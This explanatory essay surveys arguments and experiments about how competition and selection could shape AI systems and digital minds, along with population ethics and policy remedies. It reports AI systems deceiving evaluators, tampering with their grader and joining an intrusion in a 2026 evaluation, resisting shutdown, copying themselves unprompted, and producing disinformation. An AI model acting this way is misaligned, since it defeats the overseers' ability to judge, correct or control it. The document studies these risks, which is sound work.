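Hendrycks expects AI agents to gain an advantage by misbehaving. He calls an agent selfish if it tends to spread its own traits at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, because the mother will then mate again sooner. A gene that made males spare all cubs would soon die out. By this definition, an AI that takes over a person's job is often behaving selfishly.

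In his scenario, some companies tell their AI never to break the law, and others tell it not to get caught. An AI with the weaker rule has more options, so it will generally outperform one with the stricter rule. Companies check their AI's work at first, but after months without errors they drop the checks to save money, and rivals have to do the same. Systems last longer if they are hard to switch off, perhaps because they run a power grid or their users have grown fond of them. The surviving systems would act as if they had power-maximizing values, although nobody had chosen those values.

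Hendrycks thinks building some safe systems would not prevent this, because other developers would build less scrupulous ones that would outcompete them. He allows that unprecedented global coordination could stop the process.

Which traits spread depends on what gets an agent copied, which Lewontin's conditions do not specify. Unlike with lions, where nobody decides which ones have cubs, people have so far decided which AI systems to copy.

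### AI as a domesticated species

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich base their reply on this difference. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people kill aggressive dogs or keep them from breeding. AI is likewise domesticated, in that people control its reproduction. Developers, customers and regulators mostly want helpful systems, so a system that grabbed power would leave fewer successors.

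Domesticated AI could still be dangerous. An army could breed AI to kill, just as some people breed dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that "feral" AI, which copies itself without supervision, would probably become selfish and resist being switched off if it competed for computing time and money over many generations.

Boudry and Friederich argue that market competition does not by itself make a technology dangerous. Flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about crashes and governments set standards. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. They concede that AI has many more uses than aircraft and that engineers understand much less about how it works. Another difference is that a plane crash is public and kills the airline's own customers, while AI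 may do harm that its buyers never notice or that falls on other people, like the waste from the fish farms.

An AI might also behave well only because it knew that people were selecting it. Boudry and Friederich answer that this objection assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For selection to produce such an AI, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers responding effectively. But if testers remove only the misconduct they recognize, the forms they miss will spread, even if no AI starts out wanting to hide anything. In the earlier example, corner-cutting survives as long as developers catch less than a third of it.

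Planning does not remove competition for scarce resources. In Hanson's scenario, em families plan every copy and still undercut each other until wages are close to the cost of hardware. Boudry and Friederich suggest that blind selection is losing its power altogether, since industrial societies have escaped the high birth and death rates that Malthus described and people now design much of what used to evolve. Very intelligent AI systems would presumably plan their own development too. This may be right about how new designs arise, but it does not rule out the kind of competition Hanson describes.

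### The exchange of 2026

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about AI that can evolve. Their abstract, in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. In Tierra, a simulated world of the second kind, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasites, deception and arms races evolved without anyone designing them.

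In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts the distinction but denies that current AI is close to an ecosystem. The three scientists had pointed to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly rewrites its own code and tests the new versions. Boudry replies that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which versions have successors.

The scientists also thought that comparing AI to farm animals was falsely reassuring. Farmers breed cows for milk, which does not make cows harder to control, but developers breed AI for intelligence, the advantage that lets people control cows. Boudry points out that chess programs far surpass every grandmaster and are no harder to control than before. This is good evidence that skill need not bring a desire for power, but weaker evidence about agents that can write software and spend money, because a chess program can only choose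 moves.

There is also disagreement about who does the selecting. Anyone can copy and modify an openly available model. Even if its developer selected for docility, later users might select for holding people's attention or evading filters. Boudry sees this as breeding by many people at once, as when medieval farmers developed different crops, and attributes any harm to human purposes. Tobacco companies, for example, designed cigarettes to be addictive. But a company may have little choice about what to select for if rivals would otherwise take its customers, so human selection can also lead to a race to the bottom.

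Both sides expect feral AI to be hard to eliminate, because imperfect attempts to remove it would favour the versions that escaped, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and security software, with well-behaved AI hunting the feral kind. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Humans did drive several large species to extinction, but he thinks feral AI would face more capable opponents than those animals did.

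Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argued that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a model fails disastrously once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the problem, but a billion uses would produce about a thousand failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting security flaws. These experiments show that AI has some of the abilities it would need to go feral, but not that the copies could keep paying for computing power.

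Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders judged dogs by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genetics. He also argues that language models do not deceive in the biological sense, because a model's spread does not depend on whether it fools anyone. That would change if developers kept the versions that users or testers rated highest and they could not always tell good work from work that looked good.

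Heylighen (2026) similarly argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models produce things for others and lack the drive that makes living things compete for resources. This is a reason to doubt that today's models secretly want power, but it does not rule out harmful selection, because selection does not require wants. Boudry himself observes that a virus may not "want" to kill anyone but can still do great damage.

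Boudry and his critics disagree less about policy than about theory. He supports banning the release of self-replicating agents, though he thinks the danger is less imminent than they do. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

### When AI systems design their successors

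*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a possible future in which AI systems design new AI while people still control the computers. Each program proposes successors, and its fitness is the amount of computing power people give them. Biological mutations are usually small, but a redesign can change almost everything, so Harris assumes that no earlier program ever recurs.

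In this model, fitness need not rise. If every program designs a slightly worse successor, average fitness keeps falling, because people have nothing better to select. A program's long-run success depends on the fitness of its whole line of descendants. Suppose one program has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while another program and its descendants all have a fitness of 2. The first line is larger after one generation, but after ten the second is more than 300 times as large.

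Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which is equally fit and only copies itself. Locked copies preserve each improvement while other programs continue to produce new designs, and the fittest locked copies eventually outgrow everything less fit. If fitness has no upper limit, new designs can repeatedly outnumber all the older locked copies and then produce a large share of failed successors.

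High fitness among programs is good for people only if people reward the right things. Harris considers a case in which fitness is the sum of real capability and success at deceiving human evaluators, and the two evolve independently. Under the same conditions, both rise to their maximum. If capability can add at most 5 to fitness and deception at most 2, the population's fitness approaches 7. Honest programs with a fitness of 5 would lose even to equally capable ones that gained only 0.1 from deception, though more slowly.

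If deception diverted effort from capability, it would spread only where it raised fitness more than the lost capability lowered it. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on objective tasks instead of by human judgement. Programs might still exploit flaws in the tasks, but they would no longer gain from deceiving people.

The model leaves out communication among AI systems. It also excludes copying code from one line to another, which Boudry and Friederich consider an important feature of AI development. It tracks each type's share of the population rather than its members' income, so it can help show which traits survive but not whether surplus disappears.

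### Helpfulness as insurance

If helping people uses resources that an AI could use to copy itself, selection would seem to favour AI that does not help. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, describe how helpfulness could survive. Copies of one model share software and computers, so a single failure can disable all of them. If people then prefer to restore the copies that have helped them, helping works as insurance against such failures.

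In their model, each copy in a line of AI systems either helps people, which costs it a fraction c of its resources, or spends everything on replication. A failure hits the whole line with probability p in each AI generation. People restore a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help. The AI may also be able to restore itself, and k is its capacity to do so as a fraction of people's capacity. When people offer no other rewards, and s is greater than one half, selection favours a line in which the share of helpful activity is

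p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + k)/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative, or one if it is greater than one. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is larger when people restore unhelpful copies by mistake and when AI can recover without them. The table shows the result for a 2 per cent chance of failure and a 10 per cent cost of helping.

| Accuracy of people's restoration (s) | AI's own capacity to recover (k) | Share of activity that helps people |
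|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | none | 20 per cent |
| 95 per cent | none | 15 per cent |
| 90 per cent | none | 8 per cent |
| 85 per cent | none | none |
| 100 per cent | 10 per cent of people's | 10 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 25 per cent of people's | none |

In the first row, a line that never helped would die out at the first failure. If all of a line's copies helped, they would all survive a failure, but the line's growth factor would be 10 per cent lower in every normal generation. If only a fifth helped, the growth factor would be 2 per cent lower, and a fifth of the copies would survive a failure. After 49 normal generations and one failure, this mixed line would be about 13 times as large as the line that always helped.

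This result requires copies to choose independently. If every copy in a line made the same choice, the line could not spread its risk, and selection would generally favour either always helping or never helping. With the figures in the fifth row, it would favour never helping. Copies of a single model may well behave alike, which makes the small but positive shares in the table less certain.

People could also reward helpful systems in normal times. If they targeted the rewards perfectly, a reward worth 10 per cent of an AI's normal output of new copies would make up for what the AI lost by helping. Selection would then favour systems that always helped.

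Lo and Zhao describe several ways the protection could weaken. AI systems might invest in their own ability to recover. Even if they didn't, their population could outgrow people's limited capacity to restore them. In the fifth row of the table, AI can recover on its own a tenth as well as people can restore it, so k is 10 per cent. If the number of copies doubled and people's total capacity stayed the same, each copy would have half as much human help available, and k would rise to 20 per cent. The helpful share would then fall from 10 per cent to less than 0.5 per cent.

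People might also stop choosing AI systems carefully. Checking which systems have been helpful takes one person's effort but benefits everyone, like running a filter on the fish farmers' lake. As fewer people check, AI systems gain less from helping, which gives people even less reason to check.

Some help from AI does not guarantee that humans survive. In the model, unhelpful activity harms people, so their numbers can fall even when selection favours a little help. A smaller human population can restore fewer systems, which further weakens the incentive to help. But if AI cannot recover by itself, a decline in human numbers also makes it more vulnerable to failures. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, such AI cannot drive the human population to zero.

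Punishing unhelpful systems may not by itself replace this incentive. If people cannot judge accurately, severe penalties can favour systems that appear helpful or evade control. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The case shows that AI systems under human control may act against the process meant to judge them, although it did not involve evolution over many generations.

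### Experiments with language models

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) deliberately created selection among language-model agents. Each market had 20 agents that ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, all the agents solved the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers.

Agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined them 500 for each error. Another charged them 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. The model replaced each one by writing a variation on the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. In a third group without payments, the researchers replaced two agents at random in every round. They ran each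 condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for errors | 37 to 94 per cent | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37 to 10 per cent | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38 to 67 per cent | 310 to 383 |

The second market charged agents only for tokens, and their accuracy collapsed. Agents that worked through the problem step by step wrote more and made fewer errors, so selection for shorter output also removed the step-by-step work. Surviving prompts contained instructions such as "You are a silent calculator." In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

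No agent knew the payment rule or received any feedback, so none could have planned to cheat. Selection can work even when agents don't understand it, as Alchian argued about firms.

The changes in the group without selection were not statistically significant, but they suggest that rewriting prompts may by itself make agents more careful. Part of the rise to 94 per cent may therefore not have been due to the fines. Final accuracy was still significantly higher with fines than without selection.

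These markets were breeder scenarios, since people had set the payment rules, yet one bred nearly useless agents. The result supports both Boudry's view that the outcome depends on what people select for and his critics' worry that people may get traits they never meant to select. Harris's objective tests could have the same problem. Scoring agents by token count removes the human judge they could deceive, but rewarding a low count still ruined the work. Customers can easily check arithmetic and refuse to pay for wrong answers, so the danger is greater for work that is hard to check.

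Other experiments suggest that results depend on the model and the setting. In one by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, described by Pilgrim and colleagues, agents played a game in which they could donate to each other, and the top half survived each generation. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among those built on GPT-4o and did not reliably increase among those built on Gemini 1.5. In another experiment, agents that bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions began to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts.

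In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing. In simulated elections, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation. On social media, 7.5 per cent more engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. The models behaved this way despite instructions to be truthful. El and Zou trained individual models rather than breeding a population, but companies that kept the most persuasive models would select for similar behaviour.

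In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues tested whether AI agents could share a scarce resource. In one simulation, five agents fished a lake that held up to 100 tonnes of fish. The remaining fish doubled every month, up to that limit, so the agents could safely catch 50 tonnes a month together. Most models overfished until the stock collapsed. Across this and two similar simulations, even the best model kept the resource going in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Agents did better when they considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Newer models might also do better, but an agreement among five agents would be harder to keep if any of them could add copies of itself.

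None of these experiments tests whether free replication drives income to subsistence, because Pilgrim and colleagues kept the population at 20 and paid 100 units per answer regardless of the number of agents. Selection improved the agents' finances. With fines, the average agent went from losing about 215 units a round to earning about 70. With token charges, the average loss fell from about 209 units to 60.

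A direct test would fix customers' total spending and let agents pay for copies of themselves. If customers spent 10,000 units a round and each agent cost 100 units to run, the argument implies that copying would continue until there were 100 agents. Tierra comes closer to this test than the language-model experiments do, because its programs multiply until they compete for memory and processing time. But Tierra has no owners or customers, so it cannot show whether owners would agree to stop copying earlier, or whether customers' spending would grow fast enough to support the extra agents.

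## Whether life at subsistence would be bad

If copying does continue until no agent earns more than it costs to run, we would know what the agents earn, but not how their lives feel or how many of them there are. People can agree that every household in the full valley has just enough grain and still disagree about whether the families are miserable and whether having more families makes up for their smaller shares.

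### What a subsistence income buys

For an upload, subsistence mostly means paying for hardware, energy and cooling. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect this to cost much less than supporting a human body. They imagine that the energy one person needs for a month might run ten digital minds for a year, or 120 times as much life. Virtual goods would also be cheap. Bostrom (2014) writes in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* that poor uploads could work in mountaintop palaces or on beaches without noise or insects.

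A reviewer of *The Age of Em* at Bayesian Investor (2016) thought it at least as reasonable to call such uploads rich people with high living expenses, and asked whether their wages would be 50 per cent or 1 per cent above subsistence. If hardware costs $2 an hour, the higher wage leaves $1 an hour to spend freely and the lower one two cents.

In a passage that Caplan quoted on Econlib (2016), Hanson writes that poor uploads would work most of the time but need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, sickness or sudden death. They could have excellent entertainment in their free time and a comfortable retirement. He adds that poverty would hurt their pride less than it does in a rich country, because most of their neighbours would be poor too.

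Caplan objected that owners could use the threat of hunger or pain to make uploads work harder. Hanson answers in his book that employers hardly ever use pain today, which suggests that it doesn't motivate people in advanced jobs. Caplan replied that free workers would quit if an employer hurt them, so the rarity of pain says little about whether it motivates. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and fear of execution strongly motivated them. Therefore, even if comfort is inexpensive to provide, that isn't enough to protect uploads unless they can also leave.

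Comforts also must not interfere with work. In *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, a reader argued that uploads indifferent to their surroundings would outcompete those distracted by them. Hanson answered that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting. This is plausible for a view from a window, but less so for a long holiday or an evening with friends. In 1994 Hanson himself had expected selection to eliminate "frills" that did not raise long-term productivity enough to offset the resources they used.

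### Misfortune and short lives

Even a comfortable agent at subsistence lacks the wealth that protects people today from their mistakes, and an upload that runs out of money loses its brain and body. A household that needs one ton of grain can survive losing half its harvest if it grows two tons, but less than 5 per cent if it grows 1.05 tons. Insurance helps when misfortunes hit different agents at different times, but not when a slump hits all of them at once.

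Many uploads would end sooner than that, since most uploads in *The Age of Em* are short-lived copies. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to erase older minds whenever a newer version could earn more on the same hardware. If each copy runs for eight hours, 1,095 copies end in each year of running time.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that such minds might have a strong claim to longer lives, because they die young when they could have lived for a long time. Hanson compares the end of a copy to forgetting a party after drinking too much, since the original loses only what happened after the copy was made. He expects selection to favour uploads that see it this way. But they would spread because this attitude is profitable, whether or not it is correct.

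### Happiness

In *This is the Dream Time*, Hanson predicts that our descendants will be "basically happy" near subsistence. His main evidence is the past. Replying to *Meditations on Moloch* on Overcoming Bias, he points out that animals with brains have competed for at least half a billion years and that about a hundred billion humans have lived. Almost all of them were poor, but he thinks their lives were worth living on average.

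Surveys offer some support for the view that life at subsistence need not be bad. Bostrom cites worldwide studies in which people rate their happiness at 3.1 on average on a scale from 1 to 4, and income per head has only a modest effect. An estimate on Astral Codex Ten is that about 10 per cent of people today have lives that contain more bad than good, and a study in India found similar numbers. Strong families or religious communities might make up for poverty there. But most people in these surveys have more than a medieval labourer did.

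An upload's wish to go on living may be weak evidence that its life is good. Hanson expects selection to favour uploads that value life even when it is hard or short, so nearly all uploads might call their lives worth living. *The Evolutionary Optimality of Decision and Experienced Utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2009) shows that evolution may favour agents whose choices differ from what they enjoy. An upload could therefore choose to exist, and to make copies, without enjoying its life.

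Clark (2007), in *A Farewell to Alms*, suggests that selection has made people harder to satisfy. Before 1800, contented people may have left fewer descendants than those who needed more than their neighbours to be happy. If uploads inherited this trait, poverty would hurt their pride even when everyone was poor, because each would want to have more than the others.

Bostrom doubts that the past is a good guide. Engineers could adjust an upload's mood directly, and under free competition its owner would choose whichever mood earned the most. Suppose an anxious upload does 1 per cent more work per hour than a cheerful one, and each runs on hardware that costs $2 an hour. If competition lowers the price of the work until anxious uploads earn just enough to cover their hardware, a cheerful one will earn about two cents an hour less than its hardware costs.

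Bostrom thinks joyful eagerness may be the best state for most jobs. If so, the upload economy could be close to paradise. But cheerfulness may have evolved partly to show others that a person was healthy and popular, and a worker with nobody to impress might not need it. An anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes might suit most employers better. Bostrom argues that this outcome could be far worse than poverty was for our ancestors. He does not predict it, but argues that nobody knows enough to rule it out.

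Shulman and Bostrom explain why engineered minds could at least suffer less than animals do. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal adds nearly as many. Evolution would therefore tend to make the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Engineers could build minds without this imbalance, and competition would not stop them if the change didn't make the minds less competitive, just as it did not stop the singing in the valley.

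Pleasure and pain might also disappear. Bostrom notes that an advanced agent could be motivated more effectively by explicitly calculating how well each action serves its goals. If the workers also lost consciousness, as in his outsourcing scenario, nothing could be good or bad for them, so their number would not matter for their own sake.

### Comparing populations

If the workers do have lives worth living, a larger number of them might make up for a lower quality of life. Suppose one world has 1 billion people with a welfare of 100 each, and another has 200 billion with a welfare of 1 each. A life stops being worth living at zero, so people at 1 are only just above that point. The larger population has twice the total welfare, 200 billion compared with 100 billion, but only one hundredth of the average.

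The total view ranks worlds by the sum of welfare, and the average view by welfare per person. A threshold view adds up how far each life's welfare is above or below some level higher than zero. If the threshold is 10, a life at 100 adds 90 to the value of the world and a life at 1 subtracts 9.

| View | 1 billion people at 100 | 200 billion people at 1 | Welfare each of the 200 billion would need for their world to be better |
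|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 billion | 200 billion | more than 0.5 |
| Average | 100 | 1 | more than 100 |
| Threshold of 10 | 90 billion | −1,800 billion | more than 10.45 |

The philosopher Derek Parfit called the total view's verdict on such cases the Repugnant Conclusion. Ryberg (2019), in *Repugnant Conclusion*, gives Parfit's 1984 wording, which is that for any population of at least ten billion people who all live very well, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives would be barely worth living. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit compares welfare to the contents of bottles, since two bottles that are more than half full hold more than one full bottle.

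This conclusion is hard to avoid, though many people find it unacceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets out an argument for it that does not assume the total view. The first step adds 199 billion people at 0.2 to the 1 billion at 100, without affecting anyone who already exists. This does not seem to make the world worse, because the added lives are worth living. Average welfare is now about 0.7. The second step sets everyone's welfare to 1. This raises both the total and the average and makes everyone equally well off, so it seems better. Someone who accepts both steps, and thinks any two populations can be compared, has to prefer the 200 billion to the original 1 billion. The usual version uses many smaller steps, so that no single step lowers the welfare of the best-off so much.

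Hanson's forecast is closer to the middle of this argument than to its conclusion. If humans stay rich on their investments while poor uploads multiply, the uploads' lives are added to the human ones. Someone who holds the average view, or uses a threshold of 10, would object to adding uploads with a welfare of 1, even if the uploads harmed nobody.

The average view also has awkward results. *Population Ethics* points out that almost everyone prefers our world of 8 billion people to a world with a single person slightly better off than our average, even though the second world has the higher average. Fake Nous' *In Defense of Repugnance* describes a worse problem, which philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion. If a billion people have a welfare of 100, adding a million tormented people at −100 lowers the average to 99.8, while adding another billion people at 90 lowers it to 95, so on the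 average view it would be better to add the tormented people.

Threshold views can be just as harsh. With a threshold of 10, a world of 1 billion people at −100 scores −110 billion, which is better than the −1,800 billion for 200 billion people at 1, whose lives are worth living. Parfit (2016) discusses a milder form, in which lives between zero and the threshold neither add to nor subtract from the total. This form avoids that result, but it implies that creating people with a welfare of 1 is no worse than creating the same number at 9, which Parfit suggests calling the Callous Conclusion. In both forms, enough people just above the threshold can still outweigh a smaller and happier population. Parfit finds this much less repugnant if lives at the threshold are already reasonably good.

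The example also assumes that a subsistence income gives a welfare of 1, which economics does not imply. If subsistence uploads had a welfare of 20, the threshold view, like the total view, would favour the larger population. If they had a welfare of −1, all three views would favour the smaller population. If the Astral Codex Ten estimate is right, someone whose life is barely worth living today is near the tenth percentile of happiness, not in constant agony.

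### A world of power maximizers

Carlsmith has asked what would be left to value if competition selected for agents that wanted growth and resources for their own sake. In ForeCast's interview *Consciousness and Competition*, he argues that such agents would not be mindless. Unlike locusts, which do not plan for the next harvest, or a cancer, which dies with its host, agents competing for galaxies must build excellent spaceships and deal with problems they have never met before. The winners would probably understand the universe far better than people do. Carlsmith takes little comfort in the complexity of their machines and thinks the moral status of the minds in charge matters more.

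Consciousness may be the most likely to survive, if it comes with the ability to examine oneself and model the world, but nobody knows whether it comes with these abilities. Pleasure might survive if it is part of getting what one wants, but Carlsmith is more doubtful about that.

Carlsmith observes that missiles and factories are well designed but not especially beautiful. This counts against some people's hope that beauty comes with good design, as it seems to in a gazelle. Useful cooperation might survive in a world at subsistence, though not necessarily kindness to the weak. Such a world might at least be varied, because rivals would keep changing their strategies.

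Carlsmith's general worry is that when two traits usually occur together, strong enough selection for only one of them will produce agents that have it without the other. Accurate mathematics makes agents more powerful, but if false beliefs in one branch gave an advantage, strong selection could produce minds that were wrong about that branch and right about everything else. He uses this example against the hope that very intelligent agents would discover what is good and act on it. Even if they did discover it, selection would weaken their motivation to act on it whenever doing so put them at a disadvantage.

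Hanson replies to Alexander that competition has had billions of years to destroy everything of value and has not done so. Carlsmith answers this kind of argument by imagining small fish that give rise to middle-sized fish, which could then give rise to big fish that would eat the middle-sized ones. A middle-sized fish can be glad that the process produced it and still want the process to stop. There has also never been competition among minds that engineers can redesign at will, so the survival of feeling in animals is limited evidence about whether it would survive in such minds.

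Hanson and Carlsmith disagree less about whether values should change. Hanson imagines descendants who communicate by text, lose most of their interest in music and enjoy other arts instead, and he does not find this terrible. Carlsmith also wants later generations to be free to change deeply, but he thinks competition could change them much more than a loss of interest in music would.

Carlsmith allows that a world of power maximizers might be acceptable, and compares it to nature, which some people admire and others find cruel. But he thinks it plausible that unconstrained competition would be extremely bad, and that this is reason enough not to simply let it run. Bostrom similarly sees great value in keeping someone able to intervene if life gets worse, and in letting workers choose death if their lives become worse than nothing. Carlsmith is also disturbed by the restrictions on competition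 that might be necessary. He regards present morality as incoherent and unfinished, and fears that a civilization that suppressed too much competition would preserve its mistakes.

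## What could keep a surplus from being competed away

A society could restrain some kinds of competition and leave the rest alone. Limits on copying protect incomes, while controls on inheritance, and taxes that change which agents multiply, mainly protect ways of life.

### Fees and quotas on copying

Suppose a new copy of an upload would earn $20 a year more than it costs to run, and investors can earn 10 per cent a year elsewhere. A permanent income of $20 a year is worth $200, because $200 invested at 10 per cent yields the same amount. A government that charges $200 for each new copy removes the incentive to make one. It could also issue a fixed number of permits and let people trade them. If permits ran out while copies still earned $20 a year above cost, their price would rise to $200.

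With a lower fee, copying continues until the extra income no longer covers the fee. If the fee is $100, copying stops when a copy's income falls to $10 a year above cost. Uploads that existed before the fee keep that $10, while new ones owe it to whoever lent them the money to pay the fee. The government could use the fee revenue to support people who have lost their wages.

The fee has to depend on how long a copy runs. Most of Hanson's em workers would run for about eight hours, in which time a copy that earned $20 a year above cost would gain less than two cents. A one-off fee of $200 would rule out such copies, whereas a charge of $20 per year of running time would affect short-lived and long-lived copies equally. The fee also has to rise if investors expect the surplus to grow. If they expect the $20 to grow by 5 per cent a year, a copy is worth $400 to them, and a $200 fee would no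 longer deter them.

Fees protect incomes only if every jurisdiction charges them. Suppose one country charges $200, its neighbour charges $50, and customers can buy work from either. Copying moves to the neighbour and continues until copies there earn only $5 a year above cost. Competition lowers earnings in the first country to the same level, and that country collects no fees. The first country could shut out foreign work, but its firms would then pay more for labour than their rivals abroad.

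Hanson argued in 1994 that without a world government or strong agreements among many countries, a ban on uploads would only postpone them. Even under a world government, some people might copy themselves in secret. He also thought delay would do harm. Computers would get cheaper in the meantime, so the change would be more sudden, and copies of the first few uploads could fill most jobs before latecomers had a chance. The harm from delay is not an argument against charging for copies from the start.

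A government might instead allow free copying and guarantee every copy an income. Bostrom expects such a programme to go bankrupt very quickly, however fast the economy grows. If it started with 1,000 times the money it needed, and its budget doubled every year while the number of recipients doubled every month, the money would fall short in less than eleven months. Shulman and Bostrom call such a population's claims on public funds "effectively insatiable". A government could afford the guarantee if it made one fixed payment to each original person, who would have to share it with any copies. People who did not copy themselves would then be safe, unless those with many copies gained enough votes to change the rule.

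### Preventing dangerous variants

Limits on copying would be less necessary if no agent inherited a wish to multiply endlessly. A copying error could introduce such a wish, but Bostrom thinks advanced technology could make these errors extremely rare. Engineers could compare a copy of an upload with the original several times before running the copy. They could also encrypt a self-replicating machine's instructions so that any random change would almost certainly destroy the machine.

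But even perfectly copied uploads would change as they learned. To prevent every unwanted change, a society might have to ban personal experimentation and social reform, and Bostrom considers such a static world undesirable in itself. Prevention also wouldn't deal with people who already have the unwanted disposition, and he sees no way to remove them from the population that is both practical and ethical.

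Even very good screening for uploads that want to multiply without limit would gain little time. Suppose one upload in a billion has this goal and its descendants double every month, while all other uploads only replace themselves. The descendants equal everyone else in number after 30 months. If screening makes such uploads a thousand times rarer, this takes 40 months. Bostrom therefore gives preventive measures, such as laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values, only a supporting role.

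### Taxes and subsidies

Bostrom's main proposal is to change which agents have an advantage. In his outsourcing scenario, unconscious bundles of rented modules replace complete minds because they are cheaper. Banning outsourcing would waste resources, since it is the most efficient way to do many tasks, so he would rather tax it and subsidize the kinds of mind people value.

In the earlier example, a complete upload costs $2 an hour to run and a stripped-down competitor costs $1.80. If nine workers in ten are stripped down, a tax of 2 cents an hour on each of them pays for a subsidy of 18 cents an hour for each complete upload. Both kinds can then cover their costs at $1.82 an hour. Employers still outsource any task when doing so saves more than 20 cents an hour. The policy makes an average hour of work cost about 1 per cent more than it would if every worker were stripped down.

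The rewards for helpful AI that Lo and Zhao considered would also work by changing which systems multiply. In both cases, officials must recognize what they are paying for. Nobody yet has a reliable test of consciousness, so the subsidy might go to unconscious workers that engineers designed to pass the government's test. Such a worker would gain 20 cents an hour by passing, since it would receive the subsidy and avoid the tax.

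### Secure property rights

Governments may not need to subsidize worthwhile lives, because people who value them could pay for them. Governments today see no special need to tax investment so that people will spend more on enjoying themselves. Even if wages fell to the cost of running an upload, humans with enough savings could live on the returns. In *Superintelligence*, quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, Bostrom imagines most humans in such a world as idle and very poor, but with anti-ageing medicine and virtual reality.

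Bostrom has three doubts about relying on property rights: theft or biased laws may override them, values may change, and people who want to preserve certain lives may leave others to pay for them. People with worthwhile lives could steal too, but he expects them to lose more than they gain because they would be less productive than their rivals.

Even a slow change in values could eventually move most of a group's wealth to people who do not share its values. If 1 per cent of the remaining wealth passes to such heirs in each generation and none returns, only 37 per cent is left after 100 generations. To prevent this decline, people who hold the original values would have to receive an equal amount of wealth from other groups.

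Bostrom suggests that when people leave it to one another to pay for conservation, they might all be better off if they contributed to a fund. This free-rider problem is easier to solve than the other two, since a country could pay for the fund through ordinary taxes without controlling anyone's reproduction.

Bostrom suggests that if property rights collapsed into war, some people with worthwhile lives might join the winning side and be safe afterwards. Alliances could include both them and their more efficient rivals. If minds could prove that they had permanently committed to an alliance, each side would have reason to offer good terms to agents that had not yet chosen. But Bostrom would prefer to create a stable alliance without fighting a war first.

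### Families of copies that act as one

Such an alliance might start with copies of a single mind. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes groups of related uploads whose members would accept deletion for the sake of the group. Some might accept it because they regard every copy as a continuation of themselves. Others might sacrifice themselves as soldiers do, knowing that another copy would carry on their work.

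Such a group could save a member's state when it was most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete that copy afterwards. Shulman suggests this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also teach thousands of copies by different methods and keep only the most successful ones. Replacing members regularly would stop their values from drifting apart.

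A superorganism could also keep a surplus by limiting its own numbers. An em that works twice as fast as its nearest rival can charge nearly $4.04 an hour, but if its copies compete with one another, they soon earn little more than the $2 their hardware costs. A superorganism can keep charging the higher price until an equally good rival appears, without patents or police, because its members do not undercut each other. The money belongs to the group, and its members may still work for a few hours and then end.

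Shulman also thinks superorganisms would be more willing to go to war. If a surprise attack would destroy an enemy completely, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population, people who feared for their own lives would have a strong reason not to attack. A superorganism might see the loss as no worse than the routine deletion and replacement of its members, and could use what it captured to build new hardware.

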